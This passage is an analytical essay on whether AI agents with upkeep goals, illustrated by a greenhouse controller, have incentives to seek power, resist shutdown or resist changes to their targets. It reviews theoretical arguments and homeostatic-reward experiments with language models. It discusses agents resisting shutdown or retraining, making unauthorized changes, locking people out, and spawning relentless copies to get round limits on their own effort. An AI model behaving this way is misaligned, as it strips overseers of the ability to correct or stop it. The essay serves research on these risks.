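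This is a strong objection to treating the share of permutations as a probability. A grower who asks for 18 to 24 °C is very unlikely to get an agent that tries to freeze the plants. Other mistakes are much more likely, such as a goal that refers to the thermometer reading instead of the air temperature, or that omits light and water. To estimate how often upkeep agents will resist their operators, we need evidence about mistakes like these.

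Thorstad also shows that the counts depend on how we represent shutdown. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. The states could be different ways of counting sheep, for example. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same as being off. The second possibility is more plausible, and it means that the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will want. The greenhouse agent's goal concerns the temperature, and Dreamland wouldn't help it warm the air, however many states it contained.

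Turner has since become sceptical about the practical value of this work. In a May 2023 note on his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called its narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post gave a very unrealistic picture of how reward functions work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and he referred readers to later work that treats them more realistically. That work, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the analysis from optimal policies to a range of other decision-makers, including some that learn from their environment. This deals with the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but it doesn't determine which goal a given agent has.

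### How much power would help

Even when power would help an agent, pursuing it may be a bad choice. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. In another of his examples, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own intelligence first, because doing so would delay the milk. A greenhouse agent has more time, but if it spent the evening trying to acquire a power station, it would neglect that night's frost.

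Besides the bias towards preserving desires, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires favour choices that leave less to chance and those that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such. This doesn't quite contradict Turner and colleagues, because survival and further choices often go together in the environments they study. When commenters questioned Gallow's assumptions, he replied that he had used the most natural distribution over desires he could find and asked which one they would prefer.

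The bias against chance comes from averaging over outcomes and isn't specific to regulators. Suppose the values of outcomes are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. An option that leads to one outcome for certain has an expected value with the same standard deviation. If an option leads to four outcomes with equal probability, the standard deviation of its expected value is only ½, because high and low values partly cancel. Among several options, one that leaves little to chance is therefore more likely to have the highest expected value, and also more likely to have the lowest. The bias is towards certainty of any outcome, including a frozen greenhouse, whereas an upkeep goal rewards certainty only within the target set.

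Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He compares situations by the set of *lotteries* they make available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer the situation with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, almost any agent that cares about the outcomes will prefer the larger set. Survival and free information roughly fit this pattern, since a living or well-informed agent can always act as though it were dead or ignorant.

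But most real options involve trade-offs, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes must choose between two abilities. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

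An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, does better with the veto, expecting a score of 1 compared with 11/12 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, does better with the boost, expecting 1/4 compared with 1/9 from the veto. No single ranking of the two abilities by power would therefore predict both choices.

An upkeep agent with a wide target set resembles the agent that is easy to please. It has a reason to want safeguards, such as a backup heater or a veto over leaving the door open, that protect it from a few bad outcomes. It has less reason to want the general ability to bring about whatever it likes. These safeguards are still a form of power, and a veto over people can be harmful, but they are much narrower than power over the world.

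Thorstad argues that the usual warnings about power-seeking depend on a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A result about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this, because it is equally compatible with an agent that wants to stay on to save whales. He also thinks language models understand instructions too well to pursue a simple goal regardless of the consequences. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

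An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. The newer models that made unauthorized changes during email, calendar and support-ticket tasks could presumably have explained why an agent should stay within its instructions. But the changes were small and don't support the stronger claim that Thorstad rejects. A greenhouse agent might understand that it shouldn't take over the electricity supply and still lock a door without asking.

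### Upkeep, guaranteed results and maximization

A one-off task can give an agent stronger reasons to seek power than upkeep does. Suppose the grower asks an agent to deliver 100 kg of tomatoes by October and to make sure that it has done so. If the agent maximizes the probability of success and its goal ignores costs, it has a reason to add guards, spare plants and backup heaters until the deadline. After that, nothing can change whether it delivered the tomatoes. But if the goal is for the agent to be certain that it delivered them, its work never ends, because it can always weigh them again or check the scales for faults. A task whose result must last forever, such as creating a seed collection that must never spoil, is also an upkeep task.

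An open-ended maximizer, such as an agent that grows as many tomatoes as possible, has a reason to protect its greenhouse and a further reason to acquire land for more greenhouses. More land would mean more tomatoes even in a world without disturbances. In that world, an upkeep agent would have nothing to do if its greenhouse were already within its target range.

| Goal | When further threats stop mattering | What more power can add |
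|---|---|---|
| Warm the greenhouse by Friday | On Friday | A higher chance of success until then |
| Deliver 100 kg by October and be certain of it | Never | Ever smaller gains in confidence |
| Keep it in range, with bounded disturbances | Once the agent is inside the viable set | Nothing |
| Keep it in range for a high share of the time | Never | At most the share of time it now spends out of range |
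| Never let it leave the range | At the first failure | A higher chance of lasting, which never quite reaches certainty |
| Grow as many tomatoes as possible | Never | More tomatoes and better protection |

Tarsney argues that most agents that maximize expected utility would have an incentive to seek near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. He makes exceptions for agents that already expect very good results and for those that would have to sacrifice a lot to gain such power. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, let v be the score an agent expects without seeking more power. If a successful bid for power would give it a score of 1 and a failed bid 0, the bid is worthwhile only when its chance of failure is below 1 − v.

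An agent that already keeps the greenhouse in range 98% of the time should accept no more than a 2% risk of failure in a bid for power. If the grower instead asks that the temperature never leave the range for 100 nights, and the agent has a 37% chance of succeeding, it should accept a risk of up to 63%. A tomato maximizer that expects only a thousandth of the tomatoes it could grow with near-absolute power should accept a risk of up to 99.9%, if it values every tomato equally. An upkeep goal can therefore justify a very risky bid for power, but only when the agent expects to do badly without one. The grower can often prevent this by asking for a high share of nights in range instead of a perfect record.

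## Homeostatic goals as a proposal for safer agents

A grower who asks for a high share of nights in range leaves the agent little to gain from power. Some researchers want to give AI agents in general similarly moderate goals, of having enough of something instead of as much as possible. They take the idea from *homeostasis*, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, water and other internal conditions within healthy limits. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimization and so give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

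### Several targets and a squared penalty

Under Pihlakas's proposal, an agent has several objectives, each with its own target, and it loses points for being either below or above any of them. A simple formula is

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …],

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on reflect how much each objective matters. The highest possible reward is 0, which the agent gets when everything is on target. Success with one objective can't make up for neglect of another. As Pihlakas points out, eating doesn't compensate for a lack of drink.

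Suppose the greenhouse is 5 °C too cold and its soil moisture is 2 points too low. Each unit of effort raises the temperature by 1 °C or the moisture by 1 point, and both weights are 1. Reducing a gap from g to g − 1 then lowers the penalty by g² − (g − 1)² = 2g − 1.

| Effort spent so far | Temperature gap | Moisture gap | Penalty | Saving from 1 °C more | Saving from 1 point more moisture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
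| 0 | 5 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The agent heats until the two gaps are equal, then divides its effort between them. After seven units it rests, because more heating or watering would overshoot a target.

The agent stops because it has targets, and it attends to the larger gap first because the penalty is squared. With a penalty equal to the plain distance from each target, it would still stop, but it would have no reason to start with the temperature. If the reward were simply temperature plus moisture, it would never stop, and a slightly higher weight on temperature would send all its effort into heating. (The weights also have to allow for units. Measured in tenths of a point, the moisture gap would be 20 and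 its penalty 400.)

Disturbances keep moving a greenhouse off target, so the agent would rarely be able to stop acting. Suppose a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 °C arrives after each action. Even an agent that aims perfectly at 21 °C then loses an average of 1 point per step, and locking the door would reduce this to 0.25 if it halved the disturbances. A target range is safer than a single setpoint because it leaves the agent almost nothing to gain from the lock. If the penalty begins only outside 18 to 24 °C and grows with the squared distance from the nearest edge, the average loss is about 0.0004 points per step even with the door unlocked.

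The squared penalty can also grow without limit. With a setpoint of 21 °C, the agent loses 25 points per step when the greenhouse is at 16 °C and 625 when it is at −4 °C. An agent that expects the greenhouse to freeze without it therefore has much more to lose from being switched off than one that scores 1 for a night in range and 0 otherwise. The same applies to changes in the target. Judged by its old goal, the agent loses 1 point per step if the grower lowers the setpoint by 1 °C and 16 points if the grower lowers it by 4 °C, so it has little reason to resist small changes but more reason to resist larger ones.

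A designer could cap the penalty at, say, 9 points per objective, but this would undermine the balancing of objectives. If the agent in the table had only two units of effort, it would use both on moisture and leave the temperature 5 °C too low, because reducing that gap to 3 °C would not lower the penalty.

### The agent that guards a paperclip bin

One critic of the proposal describes an agent that wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. This aversion to effort stops it from building a fortress around the bin to make theft a little less likely. But the agent could rent a server and launch a copy of itself without the aversion. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips.

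Suppose the agent scores 1 if the paperclips are there and has a 99% chance of success. A fortress would raise that chance to 99.9%, adding 0.009 to its expected score, but the effort of building it would subtract 0.05. Launching the copy subtracts only 0.001, and the copy then builds the fortress. The agent gains 0.008 because its aversion to effort applies only to its own effort, not the copy's.

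Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and regards homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. But he argues that launching the copy would still have a downside for the original agent, which would be responsible, perhaps legally, for whatever the copy did. That deters an agent only if it cares about responsibility and expects someone to notice. The objection also holds even if launching the copy carries a penalty, as long as the penalty is smaller than the benefit. A better version of this reply would penalise the agent for everything its copies spend. The penalty for the fortress would then be 0.05 whoever built it, and the agent would decline. But the designer would have to decide what else to penalise, such as the work of a security firm that the agent hires or a neighbour it persuades to help.

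Pihlakas also thinks that no powerful agent should have a single objective, and that a properly built copy would respect the original's other objectives. This helps if the fortress would harm something on the agent's list, but not if it would only take up land that nobody thought to list. The balancing in the greenhouse also depends on scarcity, because effort spent on heating isn't available for watering. Delegation removes that scarcity, since the original can attend to its other objectives while the copy guards the bin.

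His appeal to diminishing returns works only if the agent has a better use for its resources. If it has no goal besides the bin, every extra wall still helps a little, so it has no reason to stop unless that goal also penalizes using resources. The same is true of a greenhouse agent that maximizes its chance of never failing.

Finally, Pihlakas doubts that someone who orders 100 paperclips wants them to stay in the bin for ever, since the customer will presumably come and take them away. This is a good answer to the paperclip example, but it replaces a maintenance goal with an achievement goal. It doesn't apply to the greenhouse, because the grower does want it to be warm next year.

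Pihlakas plans an experiment in which an agent can create two types of subagent, one that shares its balanced objectives and one that is a runaway maximizer. The agent must learn to tell them apart and create only the balanced type. This would test whether an agent can recognize a dangerous helper, but in the objection the agent already knows that its copy will be relentless and launches it for that reason.

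### A limit on the score and a limit on effort

The bin agent's maximum score is 1, but it can always become more certain of getting that 1. A bounded score therefore doesn't by itself limit how much effort an agent will put into securing it. The same is true of the squared penalty, because an agent whose score can't exceed 0 may still find ways to bring its expected penalty closer to 0.

Another critic argues that a homeostatic agent is really a maximizer if it tries to reduce the probability of future departures from its targets. If it doesn't, it only reacts to departures that have already occurred and won't be very capable.

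An agent can look ahead without minimizing risk. For example, it might take extra precautions only when it predicts more than a 1% chance that the temperature will leave the target range that night. Once a forecast and a heater have brought the risk down to 1%, it has no reason to seek further control. This limits its effort if it can reach the threshold with the means it already has.

In return, the grower has to accept some failures, which is fine if the temperature recovers by morning, but not if one cold night kills the orchids. If the grower instead asked for less than a 1% chance of *ever* failing, with no end date, the agent would have to keep lowering its hazard, and its effort would no longer be limited.

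The critic also doubts that training would produce an agent that is both very capable and so easily satisfied. Experiments have so far tested the more basic question of whether existing AI systems can keep to a target at all.

### Reinforcement learning with homeostatic rewards

Pihlakas built a set of environments in which an agent searches a 5 × 5 grid for food. In the simplest one, eating always earns points. In the four homeostatic versions, the agent also loses points when its food level is too low or too high, and in three of them it has to regulate drink as well.

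He trained agents with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. Each training run lasted about a million steps and was followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. He repeated this process 100 times. For comparison, he tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. He also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, but his budget limited it to one practice episode and one test episode per task. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

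| Task | Random moves | Best of the nine trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best trained agents easily learned to eat as much as possible, but when they had to keep their food level in range, none did noticeably better than moving at random. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. When the layout stayed the same in training and testing, the best trained agent improved to −72.91, still a very poor score.

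This is good evidence that rewarding homeostasis doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't produce such agents, since these were standard algorithms with limited training. The average scores also combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. GPT-4o-mini scored much better, at 11.35, on a food-sharing task that penalizes hunger but not overeating. That suggests its problem was eating too much, although the task also gave it points for letting another agent eat.

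Another task tested whether agents could preserve a supply of food that regrows more slowly when little is left. The random agent scored 9.04, more than any other agent, because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread.

Average scores can also hide occasional severe failures. In some of the DQN experiments, Pihlakas saw agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. If a grower installed ten independently trained agents, each with a 5% chance of failing badly, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would do so.

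### Language models over a hundred steps

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models simpler tasks in text. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In the homeostasis tasks, the model had to keep an internal level near 100 while random fluctuations pushed it up and down. At each step, the model received the current level and the full history of its earlier choices and their results, then chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the level, but if the level was too high, the model could only consume nothing and wait.

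Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to regulate, but had systematic failures with two independent levels, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well until about step 41, then kept consuming for one level even though it was already too high. By step 100 that level was 227 points above its target, while the other was only 5 points off.

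In another trial, the model began to consume more each time, reaching 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units, and finished 10,978 points above the target. In the trial excerpts that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published, fluctuations never lower a level by more than 7 points in a step. At that rate, the level would take over 1,500 steps to come back down, so it could not have recovered within the 100-step task. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a much milder published failure, in which the model consumed only 0 or 7 units at a time and one level drifted 15 points too high.

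A third task had no upper targets. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two resources, and each additional unit of a resource earned less as the model's total of that resource grew. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected both resources at first, but from step 11 it collected only one, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balancing was beneficial improved performance, but some trials still failed. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105.

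These failures are some evidence against the homeostatic proposal, which relies on several objectives to keep an agent moderate. The models coped with a single target but failed when they had two. Claude's 100 days of tending Sol, a tomato plant, are a small piece of evidence for the proposal, because that task involved temperature, humidity and soil moisture together.

We can't tell from the paper how common the failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked through the records by hand and published examples of each kind of failure, but did not report overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would be misleading because the failures start at different steps and can affect either objective. This is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could have counted the trials that failed. They also write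 that models usually don't recover once they have gone wrong. In one of the published trials, GPT-4o mini waited while an excess fell from 48 to 31 points, but then started consuming again.

The instructions may have contributed to the failures. They told the models to aim for the best rewards and said that these depended partly on the action taken. Consumption itself also earned some reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reply that the models couldn't gain by exploiting this reward, since the actions that earned the most were also the desired ones. So the models failed even to maximize reward, but the wording could still have encouraged that mistake.

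*BioBlue* suggests that the models may copy patterns in their own recent actions, fall back on maximization when uncertain, or have learned from training that success with one objective can replace success with another. The steady increase from 310 to 325 looks more like the continuation of a number sequence than a deliberate attempt to get more of something. A later version of the abstract also favours pattern copying, but does not explain why it causes trouble only when there are several objectives.

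Both models date from 2024. Neither *BioBlue* nor the grid-world paper includes results for newer ones, so the failures may be weak evidence about the agents a grower could use in 2026. Pihlakas and colleagues also point to *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine over very long periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs, for example because it lost track of its orders. These breakdowns were not clearly related to when the model's working memory filled up. The task is closer to ordinary upkeep, although its aim was to make money, not to hold anything within a range.

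### Drifting into maximization is not power-seeking

An agent with a maintenance goal can fail by no longer pursuing the goal, as when it raises a level 10,978 points above its target, or by pursuing it too far, as when it locks out visitors to keep a greenhouse at 21 °C. The *BioBlue* experiments provide evidence only about the first kind of failure. The models could choose how much to consume, but they could not reduce the fluctuations at their source, prevent a change of target or avoid shutdown, so even a model strongly inclined to do these things could not have shown it.

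The interference experiments with sushi did give agents such an option, but those agents were protecting the state of the world as a side effect of another task. Well-known cases in which language models resisted shutdown or broke out of a test environment mostly involved tasks that end, so they don't show whether a maintenance goal makes this behaviour more likely.

Researchers could test whether a maintenance goal makes a model interfere more by giving the same model two versions of a greenhouse task, one that ends on Friday and one with no end date. Both would include a lock on the door and a switch that turns the agent off. They could then vary whether a cold night kills the plants and whether a good thermostat is ready to take over. If the model interfered more in the version without an end date, but only when failure was permanent and it had no replacement, its behaviour would match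 the incentives the theory predicts. If it interfered equally often in every version, its training would be a more likely cause than the maintenance goal.

Pihlakas plans some related experiments. In one, agents could obstruct superiors who try to change their objectives. In another, an agent could take a better reward at another agent's expense.
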